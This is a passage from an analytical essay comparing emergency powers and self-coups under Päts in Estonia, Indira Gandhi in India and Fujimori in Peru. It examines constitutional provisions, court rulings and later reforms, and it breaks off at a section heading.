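In September 1934 Päts extended the emergency by a year, which postponed the elections again. He then recalled parliament, hoping to form a majority that supported him. Instead, the members narrowly elected an opposition chairman, and speakers from several parties demanded the postponed elections. The deputy prime minister, Karl Einbund, ended the session on 2 October with a decree that Päts had prepared in advance. Einbund announced that parliament would from then on have a "silent existence". Estonians call the years from 1934 to 1940 the silent era.

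Päts abolished all political parties in March 1935 and created a single government organisation, the Fatherland League. That September, Larka tried to use the constitution's procedure by proposing a referendum on an amendment that would prevent the government from postponing elections. Five days later Päts decreed that no such proposal could go forward during the emergency without his permission, which he then refused.

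A plebiscite in February 1936 authorised Päts to convene an assembly to revise or replace the constitution. It passed with 76 per cent of the vote, but the government had allowed no campaign against it. Kasekamp points out that the constitution gave him no right to call such a plebiscite. Most of the opposition boycotted the assembly elections, and only 30 of the 80 districts were contested.

The new constitution took effect in January 1938. It ended the people's right to initiate laws by referendum, the procedure that had brought the League its victory. Päts extended the emergency once more and made many of its restrictions on civil rights permanent. In the parliamentary elections that February, government candidates won 47 per cent of the vote and 54 of the 80 seats in the lower house. The constitution provided for a popular presidential vote only if the three nominating bodies disagreed.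 All three chose Päts, so he became president without a popular vote.

Päts carried out his self-coup in two stages. He took unlawful powers in March 1934 with parliament's consent, then silenced parliament in October after it had turned against him. In Schmitt's terms, Päts had presented the emergency as a commissarial dictatorship, which suspends the constitution temporarily to defend it, but it became a sovereign dictatorship, which seeks to replace the constitution.

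### Did the League plan a coup?

Päts said he had acted at the last minute, on information that the League was about to take to the streets with armed soldiers. For decades most historians accepted some version of this account and called his action a preventive coup. Kasekamp rejects the account, partly because a party expecting to win an election had little reason to seize power beforehand. Päts's appointment diary for 12 March lists nearly everyone who carried out the operation, including the head of the military academy. Müller later said Päts had already planned to act that night and that Laidoner had brought the operation forward by half a day. The government also left the communications sites unguarded, although rebels would have tried to capture them first.

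The police had every reason to find proof against the League. Yet after 8,487 interrogations and 1,337 searches, the army's chief prosecutor secretly reported to Laidoner that there were no grounds for charging it with trying to overthrow the existing order. Prosecutors settled for a charge of belonging to an association that threatened public safety. In June 1935 a military court convicted 37 of the 39 defendants and gave them suspended sentences of a year or less.

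Foreign diplomats doubted the official story from the start. The British consul found Päts's speech to parliament disappointing because it contained no sensational disclosures. The Latvian envoy wrote on 13 March that the League would have had a motive for a coup only if it had lost the election. The diplomats Kenkmann studied generally concluded that the government had feared defeat at the polls. Most of their information came from the League's political rivals, which makes their doubts more credible.

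Söödor (2002), in a review of Kasekamp's *The radical right in interwar Estonia* (2000), asked why the League's leaders destroyed their records if it was innocent, and why some members claimed after the referendum that the people had given them a mandate to take power. The leaders could reasonably have destroyed the records to protect members, because they knew that a ban was coming and the police could have used membership lists to find people to punish. The government later expelled at least 1,247 men from the Civil Guard, a volunteer reserve force, for political activity on the League's behalf. Kasekamp agrees that some "hot-heads" wanted to take power in October 1933, but the leadership saw no need to abandon a legal strategy that was working. Still, the destroyed records leave a gap in the evidence, and prosecutors collected many campaign threats to take power by force if Larka lost.

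The League did plan a coup in 1935. Sirk escaped from prison and fled to Finland, where in July he asked a colleague to prepare to overthrow Päts by force. He decided to go ahead in October, after Päts had blocked the proposed referendum. About 200 men were to surround a Tallinn theatre on 8 December, during the Fatherland League's congress, and seize Päts, Laidoner and the cabinet. According to an account on eesti.ca, an Estonian-Canadian news site, the plotters had already called it off for lack of men when police arrested them on 7 December. The plot shows that the leaders were willing to use force once they had no legal way to return to politics, but it is little evidence of their plans in March 1934, when they expected to win an election within weeks.

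### The case for Päts

Päts's best defence is that the League threatened the constitution even if it was not planning a coup. Hitler had just shown that a movement could take office legally and then destroy the constitution, and the League had given Estonians reason to fear the same. In December 1933 it called for a ban on the Socialist Party, the confiscation of the party's property and the removal of its deputies. League members broke up Socialist meetings, and many army officers sympathised with the League. Tõnisson's milder ban had only made it more popular. A League president would also have had the power to rule by decree, and by the time he abused it, it might have been too late to stop him. The logic of militant democracy therefore favoured acting before the vote.

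The political scientist Juan Linz thought Estonia would have become undemocratic even without the coup, with a fascist movement playing an important part. According to Kenkmann, Giovanni Capoccia, who compared how interwar European democracies responded to extremist parties, took a similar view in 2005. Kenkmann is unconvinced, because foreign scholars had few detailed studies of Estonia to work from. Kasekamp concludes that the League resembled fascist movements in many ways but was not one, and he leaves open whether it would have respected democracy in office. The League was not certain to win either. The Finnish envoy expected a second round, in which the Socialists planned to support Päts or Laidoner against Larka.

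Päts's candidacy weakens the defence considerably. He was third in the signature count, short of the 10,000 he needed, when he declared the emergency and put another candidate in charge of the army. A week later he postponed the election in which both men were standing. Rossiter wanted to prevent this kind of situation when he wrote that nobody should award himself emergency powers. Päts's personal interest is a good reason to want someone else to judge the danger, though it does not prove that the danger was invented.

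Both men had also recently been willing to stand as the League's candidate. In late 1933 Päts approached Sirk through an old friend, but the talks failed because Päts would not take instructions from the League's executive. Sirk and the Settlers' Party then asked Laidoner to be their joint candidate. He accepted and agreed to make Sirk prime minister if parliament supported the appointment, but the League dropped him just before its December congress. Within four months both men described the League as a danger to the state. The rough election campaign may have changed their minds, but in November neither seems to have considered the League too dangerous to work with.

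The length of the emergency is even harder to defend. An imminent threat from the League could have justified a ban and perhaps a short delay to the election, but not closing parliament or abolishing the democratic parties that the League was supposed to be threatening. The 1935 plot was a real danger, but Päts used it to replace the constitution rather than to return to it. In November 1937 Einbund, now prime minister and known as Kaarel Eenpalu, told former League members that the accusations against them had been exaggerated and invited them to join the government's election campaign, but the emergency continued. Päts had wanted a presidency since 1919, and in 1932 he had proposed almost the same constitutional assembly that he convened in 1937. Whatever he believed in March 1934, by 1937 the League had become a pretext for these reforms.

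### Finland and the Lapua movement

Finland faced a violent radical right a few years earlier and kept its parliament. The Lapua movement, which began in 1929, wanted to eradicate communism and used physical intimidation against its opponents. According to Kasekamp, the authorities at first tried to appease the movement by endorsing its aim, doing nothing to stop the violence and, in 1930 and 1931, giving in to its demand for anti-communist laws, which needed a two-thirds majority in parliament.

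The movement then lost much of its middle-class support because of its lawlessness and growing demands. After a confused rebellion in Mäntsälä in February and March 1932, the government banned the movement. Its supporters founded a successor party, the Patriotic People's Movement, that June. The authorities allowed this party to stand for parliament, and it won 14 of the 200 seats.

The Finnish government banned an organisation without cancelling an election, and its opponents could return as a minority party. However, the earlier appeasement had harmed Finland's Communists, so the country is only partly a model of democratic defence. Its government also had an easier decision than Estonia's because Lapua had lost support and started an open rebellion, which gave the authorities a specific act to punish. The Estonian League, by contrast, was gaining votes and had ordered its members to obey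 the law.

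## India 1975: an emergency that kept to most constitutional forms

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister from 1966, kept parliament sitting and won its votes throughout the emergency she began in June 1975, whereas Päts had silenced Estonia's parliament when it turned against him. Over the next 21 months, her government detained tens of thousands of people without trial and censored the press, and it could cite an article of the constitution for most of this.

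### From the Allahabad judgment to the proclamation

On 12 June 1975, Justice Jag Mohan Lal Sinha of the Allahabad High Court set aside Gandhi's 1971 election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, because she had used the services of a government official. She appealed, and on 24 June Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer of the Supreme Court granted a conditional stay. According to the magazine The Week, she could remain prime minister but could not vote in the Lok Sabha until the court decided her appeal. The opposition wanted her to resign. Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence movement who led a mass protest campaign, told a rally in Delhi on 25 June that the police and the army should not obey illegal orders.

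Around midnight, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation that "a grave emergency exists whereby the security of India is threatened by internal disturbances", as T. P. S. Chawla, a Delhi High Court judge, later quoted it.

The fullest account of the next hours is *When the Cabinet approved Emergency*, which draws on a later official inquiry. It is an extract from the memoirs of Goyal, a lawyer who had acted for Gandhi's opponent in the election case. The home secretary, the law minister and the director of the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence service, learned of the proclamation only on 26 June. The cabinet met at 6 a.m. that day and approved the proclamation, which the president had already signed. By then police were arresting opposition leaders.

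### What Article 352 allowed

Article 352 of the constitution, as it stood in 1975, let the president proclaim an emergency if he was satisfied that war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened the country's security. It did not define internal disturbance. Parliament had to approve the proclamation within two months by an ordinary majority, and once approved, the emergency had no end date. The emergency proclaimed in December 1971 over a two-week war with Pakistan was still in force when the 1975 emergency began.

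Under Article 358, a proclamation of emergency automatically freed the government from the limits set by Article 19, which protects freedom of speech, assembly and association. Article 359 allowed the president to suspend the right to go to court over other fundamental rights. On 27 June he suspended that right for Articles 14 (equality before the law), 21 (life and personal liberty) and 22 (safeguards for people under arrest).

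Gandhi did not consult the cabinet before the proclamation, although the government's rules of business required a proclamation of emergency to go there first. Her defenders pointed to Rule 12, which lets a prime minister permit departures from those rules. According to the journalist Inder Jit, legal experts replied that the rule covers departures by other ministers, not the prime minister's own. Urgency was a weak excuse, since the ministers were able to meet by six in the morning.

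From then on the government followed procedure closely. It got the agreement of Sheikh Abdullah, the chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, before extending the emergency to his state. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house, approved the proclamation on 22 July and the Lok Sabha on 23 July, well within the two-month limit. Even postponing elections was lawful, because the constitution let parliament extend the Lok Sabha's five-year term by a year at a time during an emergency. The term was due to end in March 1976, and parliament extended it twice. Päts had no such provision when he postponed Estonia's elections.

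### Gandhi's justification

Gandhi announced the emergency on the radio and said it was "nothing to panic about", as quoted in Time's *Mrs. Gandhi's Dangerous Gamble*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time that she accused her opponents of stirring up separatist feeling to encourage the armed forces to revolt. She later cited Narayan's words about illegal orders as evidence.

Indira Gandhi's supporters in parliament also alleged a foreign threat. In the Rajya Sabha's *Resolution seeking approval of Proclamation of Emergency* (1975), the Communist member Bhupesh Gupta argued that India's "right reactionary forces" had always had American support. In the Lok Sabha (1975) record for 22 July, Gandhi complained that a critic on the left had spared the "communal parties", those organised around religion, because his party had made a deal with them. These arguments follow the reasoning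 of militant democracy but apply it to a protest movement instead of a fascist party.

Two of Indira Gandhi's advisers offered a more modest defence. *A peek into the crucial events from June 12 to June 26* (Sharada Prasad, 2021) reports that her principal secretary, P. N. Dhar, and her information adviser, H. Y. Sharada Prasad, blamed the emergency on a string of political miscalculations rather than a wish to save her job. The account is by the information adviser's son, so it gives both an insider's view and a family's.

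The government had reason to be alarmed when Narayan, a popular leader, invited soldiers to judge for themselves which orders were legal. But he asked them to refuse illegal orders, which falls short of asking them to revolt, and the government could have charged him if it thought otherwise. It could also detain people without trial under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act of 1971 (MISA). Krishan Kant, a dissident in Gandhi's own Congress party, made this point in the Rajya Sabha, where he asked why the whole nation should be punished if only a handful of people were plotting. He said that the police had used MISA for the arrests of 26 June before the emergency was proclaimed. The proclamation was signed at midnight, so his timing is doubtful, but he was right that the power already existed.

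On 11 July, sixteen days after the proclamation, the Intelligence Bureau sent the home ministry a 34-page report titled "The Threat of Grave Internal Disturbance: The Need for the Proclamation of an ...". The bureau's director learned of the proclamation only after the president had signed it, so the report cannot have been the basis for the decision.

Another document complicates the usual story that Gandhi acted only because of the Allahabad judgment. Outlook's *Dark Chapter & Worse* describes a handwritten note to her from Siddhartha Shankar Ray, the chief minister of West Bengal, dated 8 January 1975. It sets out a plan by Ray and three other Congress politicians for an internal emergency and mass arrests, and includes a complaint that nobody had yet prepared a list. If the note is genuine, people close to Gandhi wanted an emergency five months before the judgment put her seat at risk.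 That slightly weakens the charge that she acted purely out of self-interest, but also the claim that she was responding to a sudden danger in June. The protests were real, but they still most likely served as a pretext, because she had managed without an emergency until a court threatened her office.

### Detentions, censorship and the Shah Commission

After Gandhi left office, the new government appointed an inquiry on 28 May 1977 under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice. The Shah Commission produced three reports. According to The South First's *Fifty years of emergency a bygone experience really*, the commission concluded that the emergency was Gandhi's decision alone and that nothing justified it. It also documented illegal detentions, forced sterilisations and demolitions, and the influence of her son Sanjay, who held no government office.

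In the first days, the government admitted to holding more than 870 people. The commission estimated that the total held under preventive detention laws reached nearly 111,000, according to Republic World (2023).

The cabinet agreed to press censorship on the evening of 26 June, and an order dated the same day required editors to submit any report on a range of government actions for approval. RSS Chennai's *Shah Commission Report during Emergency* (2019) reproduces some of the commission's findings with paragraph numbers. The RSS is a Hindu nationalist organisation that Indira Gandhi banned in 1975, so its selection is partisan. The commission found that the electricity supply to newspaper offices in Delhi was disrupted for the two or three days it took to set up the censorship. The chief censor also forbade editors to leave editorial columns blank or fill them with quotations from Mahatma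 Gandhi and the poet Rabindranath Tagore. The commission found that this went beyond the rule he was acting under, so the government broke its own emergency law as well as the spirit of the constitution.

Gandhi's opponents had set up the commission, and she refused to testify, so its record contains little of her side. But the timing of the cabinet meeting and the text of the censorship orders do not depend on the commission's fairness.

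### Putting the emergency beyond the courts

Parliament passed the Thirty-eighth Amendment in the same week that it approved the proclamation. The amendment made the president's satisfaction that an emergency existed final, so that no court could question it on any ground. It also stated, retroactively, that he could issue a second proclamation while an earlier one was in force, which removed any doubt about whether the June 1975 proclamation was valid.

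The Thirty-ninth Amendment followed on 10 August, the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear Gandhi's appeal. Its new Article 329A removed the prime minister's election from the ordinary courts and dictated how the Supreme Court must decide any pending appeal. The amendment also placed MISA in the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws protected from challenge under the fundamental rights. In November the Supreme Court struck down the clause that validated Gandhi's election, but upheld the election under electoral law that parliament had changed retroactively.

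The government tightened MISA by ordinance. A new section 16A(9) barred officials from disclosing the grounds of a detention to the detainee or to a court, and section 18 denied detainees any claim to liberty under natural law or common law.

### *ADM Jabalpur* and Khanna's dissent

Detainees across India asked the high courts for habeas corpus, an order requiring the state to justify holding someone. The government replied that the president's order of 27 June had removed the detainees' right to ask. High courts in Andhra Pradesh, Kerala and Madras agreed. Several others, including those in Delhi and Allahabad, held that a judge could still check whether a detention complied with MISA itself.

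The Supreme Court of India settled the question on 28 April 1976 in *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur vs. S. S. Shukla* (1976), usually known as *ADM Jabalpur*. Four of the five judges sided with the government. They reasoned that Article 21 was the only source of a right to liberty against the state, so every habeas corpus petition was an attempt to enforce it. Because the president had suspended the right to enforce Article 21, they held that nobody had standing to bring a petition, even if the detention broke MISA or an official had ordered it out of malice.

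Justice P. N. Bhagwati tried to soften the result by writing that an unlawful detention remained unlawful and that the victim could sue once the emergency was over. This is coherent as legal theory but was of little use to detainees, because the government detaining them also decided when the emergency would end. Justice Y. V. Chandrachud wrote that the rule of law rejects "the conception of the dual State", a phrase Fraenkel had used for Nazi Germany, in which government action is immune from legal control. But the ruling gave detention orders nearly that immunity.

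Justice H. R. Khanna dissented. The Leaflet's *ADM Jabalpur the case that was but should never have been* sets out his answer to the majority's first step. He argued that the rule against the state taking away liberty without legal authority was older than the constitution and also followed from ordinary statutes such as the penal code, so it remained in force when Article 21 was suspended. His argument has the advantage of fitting the president's order, which suspended a remedy for certain constitutional rights but did not repeal the law on detention.

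According to ThePrint, Khanna had told his sister that the judgment would keep him from becoming chief justice. In January 1977 the government passed him over for M. H. Beg, a junior colleague who had voted with the majority.

### The election of 1977

That same month Gandhi called an election and released political prisoners. India voted between 16 and 20 March, and Congress lost heavily to the Janata Party, which brought several opposition groups together. The government revoked the June 1975 proclamation on 21 March, and Janata took office three days later.

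Why Indira Gandhi called the election is still disputed, and she may well have expected to win. She accepted the result, which sets India apart from Germany in 1933 and Estonia in 1934. But the emergency was still not a commissarial dictatorship in Schmitt's sense, because she had used it to change the constitution she was supposedly protecting. The Forty-second Amendment, passed in late 1976, further restricted the courts and lengthened the Lok Sabha's term to six years.

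The emergency is better described as an incumbent takeover than as a typical self-coup, since Indira Gandhi never closed parliament or the courts. She exceeded her authority when she bypassed the cabinet at the start, and her officials exceeded theirs in carrying out censorship, but parliament or the Supreme Court approved most of the rest.

Parliament created special courts in May 1979, but they sent nobody to prison for the emergency. The Janata government fell that July, Gandhi returned to power in January 1980, and the Supreme Court found that the special courts had not been legally constituted. Gandhi tried to recall copies of the Shah reports. Era Sezhiyan, a former member of parliament, later republished the reports, as the magazine Frontline recounts.

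### What the Forty-fourth Amendment repaired

The Janata government's lasting response was the Forty-fourth Amendment, most of which took effect on 20 June 1979. According to the reasons attached to Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment) Act, 1978* (1978), a proclamation of emergency has "virtually the effect of amending the Constitution". The new rules reflect that view. Footnotes to the Constitution of India's *Emergency Provisions* record most of the changes.

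| Gap in 1975–77 | Repair |
|---|---|
| "Internal disturbance" could mean almost any unrest | Only war, external aggression or armed rebellion counts |
| The prime minister could go to the president alone | The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing |
| Parliament had two months to approve, by ordinary majority | One month, with a majority of each house's total membership and two-thirds of those voting |
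| An approved emergency had no end date | It lapses after six months unless both houses renew it by the same majority |
| The Lok Sabha had no power to end it | The president must revoke it if the Lok Sabha votes against it, and a tenth of the members can force a special sitting within 14 days |
| Courts could not question the president's satisfaction | The amendment deleted that bar |
| Any emergency lifted the Article 19 freedoms | Only war or external aggression does |
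| The president could block court protection of life and liberty | He can no longer do so for Article 21, or for Article 20 on fair criminal punishment |
| Laws unrelated to the emergency shared its protection | A law must state its connection to the emergency |
| Article 329A gave the prime minister's election special treatment | The amendment deleted the article |
| The Ninth Schedule protected MISA from challenge | The amendment took MISA off the list |
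| Censors could suppress reports of parliament | A new Article 361A protects substantially true reports |

Some of these rules would have made little difference in 1975. The cabinet approved the emergency within hours of hearing about it, so requiring its approval first would probably have added only a delay and a written record. The two-thirds rule requires the same majority as a constitutional amendment, and Gandhi's government won that majority for the Thirty-eighth Amendment in the same week as the vote on the emergency.

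The change of trigger from "internal disturbance" to "armed rebellion" matters more. A minister told the Lok Sabha (1978) that some people might stretch "internal disturbances" to cover events far too small to endanger the country. Narayan's movement was not an armed rebellion, and a court could now rule that it was not. The six-month limit would also have forced a vote on the 1971 emergency long before 1975.

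Section 3 of Parliament of India's *Constitution (44th Amendment) Act, 1978* (1978) would have tightened the safeguards on preventive detention in Article 22, but it never took effect. The commencement dates printed with the Act do not include one for that section.

The Supreme Court did not overrule *ADM Jabalpur* until 2017, in *Puttaswamy*, a case about privacy. By then the Forty-fourth Amendment had long prevented a president from repeating the order of 27 June, but the majority's premise that liberty came only from Article 21 had survived. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had been one of the four judges in the 1976 majority, wrote the lead opinion in *Puttaswamy*. The Hindu's *SC overrules Emergency-era habeas corpus verdict* reports that the opinion called the majority judgments "seriously flawed" and held that the right to life existed before the constitution did.

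## Peru 1992: Fujimori dissolves Congress

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed both houses of Congress on the night of Sunday 5 April 1992. He had much less support there than Indira Gandhi had in India's parliament, which she kept open because she could win its votes. Fujimori told Peruvians on television that their existing institutions were preventing a real democracy, and he did not try to present the closure as a constitutional procedure.

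Fujimori, a former university rector, won the presidency in 1990 as an outsider. He inherited a ruined economy, a growing cocaine trade and a war with Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement that had been fighting the state since 1980 and had made significant gains (Human Rights Watch, 1993). According to El Venezolano News' *Autogolpe fallido de Castillo recuerda al fujimorazo de hace 30 años*, his party held only 32 of the 180 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and 14 of the 62 in the Senate. Even so, Congress had delegated legislative power to him 15 times, and he had used it to enact 158 laws. But it resisted parts of his austerity programme, and some of its committees were investigating killings by the security forces.

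### The address of 5 April

Fujimori opened his *Mensaje a la Nación del Presidente del Perú* (1992) with democracy rather than the war. He told viewers that his government had spent twenty months trying to build a "real democracy", in which all citizens would take part on equal terms and nobody would enjoy privileges. This would allow Peru to overcome backwardness, poverty, corruption and violence, he said, and was perhaps the country's last chance to meet its destiny. Most of the argument that followed depends on the inference that if real democracy still had to be built, an elected Congress could be an obstacle to it.

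Fujimori then called parliament ineffective and the judiciary corrupt, and accused some party leaders of a "covert conspiracy" to block the economic measures that would repair the bankruptcy they had left behind. He cited terrorism and drug trafficking mainly as evidence against these institutions. According to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022), he argued that Congress was obstructing laws needed for the economy and the fight against subversion, and that new courts would stop terrorists and traffickers from going unpunished. Hitler and Päts had each blamed a movement outside the government, but Fujimori blamed the other branches of the state, so acting against his declared enemy also removed the checks on his power.

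Fujimori's first measure was to "temporarily dissolve" Congress until voters approved a new structure for the legislature in a plebiscite. He also announced a reorganisation of the courts, the constitutional tribunal, the council that oversaw judges and the public prosecutor's office. The word "temporarily" made the measure sound like Schmitt's commissarial dictatorship, but Congress would not return in its old form. Fujimori was more open about this in a second address on 21 April, when he said he was "not destroying democracy but cleaning the ground" for a more efficient one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Given 12-Month Plan for Democracy*. That aim is much closer to Schmitt's sovereign dictatorship.

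### Troops, arrests and decree laws

The armed forces backed the president, and troops occupied the legislature that night. Soldiers with tanks took over the Palace of Justice and kept everyone out. The presidents of the two chambers, Felipe Osterling and Roberto Ramírez del Villar, were put under house arrest, as was a Supreme Court judge. These details come from *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, a report by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the human rights body of the Organization of American States (OAS), which sent several missions to Lima that spring.

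The military's joint command signed an open arrest order, and officers passed on the targets' names by word of mouth. Soldiers detained opposition politicians and the journalist Gustavo Gorriti without charge and without telling their families. According to a petition to the Commission, more than 100 soldiers surrounded the home of the former president Alan García, fired on it and searched it, but García had escaped moments earlier. The petition also alleges that they beat a deputy they found there, Jorge del Castillo, and held him for five days, hooded at first.

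The government also tried to control the news. It sent soldiers to newspapers, magazines, and radio and television stations, where they watched everyone who went in or out. The newspaper *La República* left its politics pages blank, a form of protest that India's chief censor had forbidden in 1975.

Decree Law 25418 gave the new regime its legal basis and its name, the Emergency and National Reconstruction Government. Article 4 dissolved Congress, and Article 5 allowed the government to legislate by decree. The government suspended the parts of the constitution that conflicted with the objectives it had set for itself. But Article 6 kept Peru's treaties in force, including the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights could continue to receive complaints.

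Fujimori's government then moved against the judiciary. On 8 April, it removed the comptroller general, who audited public spending, and suspended most of the work of the courts and prosecutors for ten working days. The next day it dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges and all eight members of the Tribunal of Constitutional Guarantees, the court that could have annulled its decrees. On 23 April it issued a decree that dismissed another 130 judges and prosecutors and barred judges from challenging their removal through *amparo*, a petition to protect constitutional rights.

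The arrests and the closure of the courts reinforced each other. García's wife tried to file for habeas corpus on his behalf on 12, 13 and 14 April, but security forces stopped her. India's government had needed a Supreme Court ruling to put detention beyond the reach of the courts, whereas in Peru hardly any court was functioning during those weeks. Fujimori may have been right that many judges were corrupt, but the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found no published criteria for the dismissals and no hearings. It concluded that the dismissals made the judiciary more subordinate to the executive, which was one of the defects they were supposed to correct.

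### What the 1979 constitution allowed

Peru's constitution let a president dissolve the lower chamber only under narrow conditions. *La disolución parlamentaria en el Perú* (Cairo Roldán, 2016) sets out these conditions article by article. The table compares them with the situation in April 1992.

| Condition | Situation in April 1992 |
|---|---|
| The Chamber of Deputies must have brought down three cabinets (Article 227) | It had brought down none, and had censured one minister, the agriculture minister, in 1991 |
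| The decree must state its reason and call elections within 30 days (Article 228) | Elections came after more than seven months, for a different kind of body |
| If there are no elections, the old chamber regains its powers automatically (Article 228) | Troops kept members out of the building |
| No dissolution during a state of siege or emergency (Article 229) | Much of the country was under a state of emergency because of the war |
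| No dissolution in the president's last year, and only one per term (Article 229) | Fujimori met this condition |
| Nobody may dissolve the Senate (Article 230) | Fujimori closed it too |

The ban in Article 229 is the most revealing of these. Fujimori cited the war as a reason to close Congress, but the drafters had regarded an emergency as a reason to keep it open. His breach was also much clearer than Indira Gandhi's. Lawyers could argue about whether the rules let her bypass the cabinet, but Article 230 could not be read as allowing him to send soldiers into the Senate.

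There is a respectable argument that the conditions were too strict, but it supports a prompt election for the legislature. Cairo Roldán quotes two Peruvian jurists, Marcial Rubio and Enrique Bernales, who wrote in 1981 that the three-cabinet rule was an imperfect formula. They argued that a president and a legislature could reach complete deadlock after only one cabinet had fallen, and that voters should then decide between them. Fujimori did not offer a prompt election, and he ruled by decree in the meantime.

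Members of the dissolved Congress tried to remove Fujimori under the constitution, which made his conduct grounds for removing a president. On 21 April they swore in his first vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful head of state. San Román had the better legal claim but no military support, and his presidency remained symbolic.

### Was it necessary for the war?

Fujimori gave his own version of the necessity argument in a speech to the new congress on 28 July 1993, *Mensaje del Presidente Constitucional del Perú* (Fujimori, 1993). He said that more than 22,000 people had died in the war and asked for a minute's silence. He then described the events of April 1992 as an exceptional decision, taken on his own responsibility, to correct dangerous deficiencies in the political system.

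If anything, Fujimori understated the danger. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared between 1980 and 2000, and it held Shining Path responsible for roughly half of the deaths reported to it. Judges who tried guerrillas risked assassination, and even the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found a strong consensus in Peru that the country needed better laws for prosecuting terrorism. The threat was real, unlike the supposed communist uprising in Germany, which was inflated from a single crime.

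Shining Path was a grave threat, but the most important success of the war against it is evidence that closing Congress was not necessary to meet that threat. On 12 September 1992, police in Lima captured Abimael Guzmán, the group's founder and leader, in a house above a dance studio. The officers belonged to a small intelligence group, known by its Spanish initials as GEIN, which the police had created in March 1990, before Fujimori took office. They had spent more than two years following suspects, searching safe houses and going through household rubbish, none of which required dissolving Congress or purging the Supreme Court.

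Defenders of the coup can reply that the war continued after Guzmán's capture, and that some of the new decrees helped to end it. In May 1992, for example, the government offered shorter sentences to guerrillas who surrendered or informed on others, and many accepted. That law was probably useful, but a government could have asked Congress for it, and this Congress had already delegated its powers many times. The coup also did not bring quick relief, as the worst wave of attacks on Lima came in July, more than three months after Fujimori had removed the institutions that he claimed were holding him back.

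Other decrees went well beyond what the war required, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights:

- Decree Law 25475 of May 1992 let police hold terrorism suspects for 15 days without contact with a lawyer. It also had anonymous judges try them.
- The same decree repealed the crime of forced disappearance, which applied to officials who made detainees vanish. The government restored the crime in July, but only for disappearances that were "duly established", although the purpose of the practice is to leave nothing that anyone could establish.
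- Decree Law 25659 of August 1992 sent cases of "treason", a category that now included many acts of terrorism, to military courts and denied the accused habeas corpus.

The anonymous courts also made the convictions less secure. In 2003 Peru's constitutional court ruled important parts of this legislation unconstitutional, and the state had to try Guzmán again. A civilian court sentenced him to life in prison in 2006.

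Fujimori had personal reasons for wanting to close Congress. In November 1991 an army death squad, the Colina group, had killed 15 people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima, and a congressional inquiry into the massacre ended when he closed Congress. Infobae reports that years later, at the trial of his former adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, he justified the closure by accusing the members of Congress of having wanted to remove him.

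The war against the guerrillas was real and Fujimori surely wanted to win it, but it was largely a pretext for closing Congress. The Independent reported in 1992 that Americas Watch, a monitoring organisation, had documented appalling abuses by both the guerrillas and the security forces before 5 April. Fujimori was therefore right that Peru's democracy was failing many of its citizens. But the security forces answered to him, and Congress was one of the few institutions trying to find out what they had done.

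### A popular coup

The coup was popular. In a survey of Lima that the polling firm Apoyo published forty-eight hours after the address, 71 per cent of respondents approved of the dissolution of Congress and 89 per cent wanted the judiciary restructured. The poll covered only the capital, and some respondents may have been guarded in their answers while soldiers were in newsrooms. Still, the margins are too large for fear alone to explain. Many Peruvians blamed the traditional parties for hyperinflation and a decade of war.

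More respondents supported restructuring the courts than closing Congress, but "restructuring" could mean many things besides dismissing judges by decree without a hearing. The poll measured anger at both institutions, which did not amount to consent to everything the government did to them.

Public approval helps to explain why Fujimori's self-coup succeeded, but did not make it lawful, since constitutions limit presidents partly to restrain popular ones. With the support of the army and most of the capital, Fujimori faced little threat at home. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala imitated him a year later and lost office within days, as did Pedro Castillo of Peru in 2022.

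### Pressure from abroad and the new constitution

The pressure on Fujimori came from other governments. In 1991 OAS members had agreed to meet whenever one of them suffered a sudden interruption of democracy, and on 13 April 1992 their foreign ministers met in Washington to discuss Peru. They called on Peru to restore democratic institutions immediately and sent a mission to Lima. The US secretary of state, James Baker, warned that aid would be impossible if Peru stayed on its authoritarian path, according to press reports collected in ConstitutionNet's *On the participation of the OAS and the CCD elections*.

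Fujimori changed his plans as the pressure grew. His timetable of 21 April began with a referendum on his emergency measures on 5 July, followed by a "national dialogue" about the constitution in August. A new Congress would not meet until 5 April 1993, a year after the coup. At an OAS meeting in the Bahamas on 18 May, he promised instead that Peruvians would elect a Democratic Constituent Congress, which would both write a constitution and legislate until July 1995. He set the election for 22 November, and the July referendum never took place.

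The OAS could fairly claim to have brought forward the return of an elected legislature. But it had first asked for the restoration of democratic institutions, and it settled for an election to replace them. That suited Fujimori, who needed a way to legitimize the new order. Several large parties boycotted the vote, and his supporters won 44 of the 80 seats. Nine days before the election, officers under General Jaime Salinas had tried to overthrow him and restore the 1979 constitution, and the government jailed them.

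The new congress drafted a constitution, and voters approved it in a referendum on 31 October 1993 with about 52 per cent in favour. By then the government had captured Guzmán and brought inflation down. Pajuelo argues in *5 de abril, tres décadas después* that Fujimori used the popularity of these two successes to entrench himself in power. Given those advantages, 52 per cent was a weak endorsement. Rejecting the text would not have brought back the old Congress, so voters could not use the referendum to reverse the coup.

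Several changes in the 1993 constitution favoured the president. It allowed immediate re-election, which the previous constitution had forbidden, and Fujimori won a second term in 1995. It also abolished the Senate, which no president could dissolve. Cairo Roldán's comparison of the two texts shows that the new one let a president dissolve Congress after the fall of two cabinets instead of three, and that it lifted the ban on dissolution during a state of emergency but kept it during a state of siege. A small standing committee of Congress would stay in office after a dissolution.

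The U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1993* (1994) recorded that Peru had "formally ended the constitutional crisis". The word "formally" is apt because, under Maxwell Cameron's 1998 definition of the self-coup, the referendum that appears to end the emergency is the self-coup's last step. His definition follows the Peruvian sequence closely because Peru was one of the three countries he compared, with Guatemala and Russia. Peru's referendum gave the new constitution a democratic basis it would otherwise have lacked, but could not make the closure of Congress lawful after the event.

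### The later judgments

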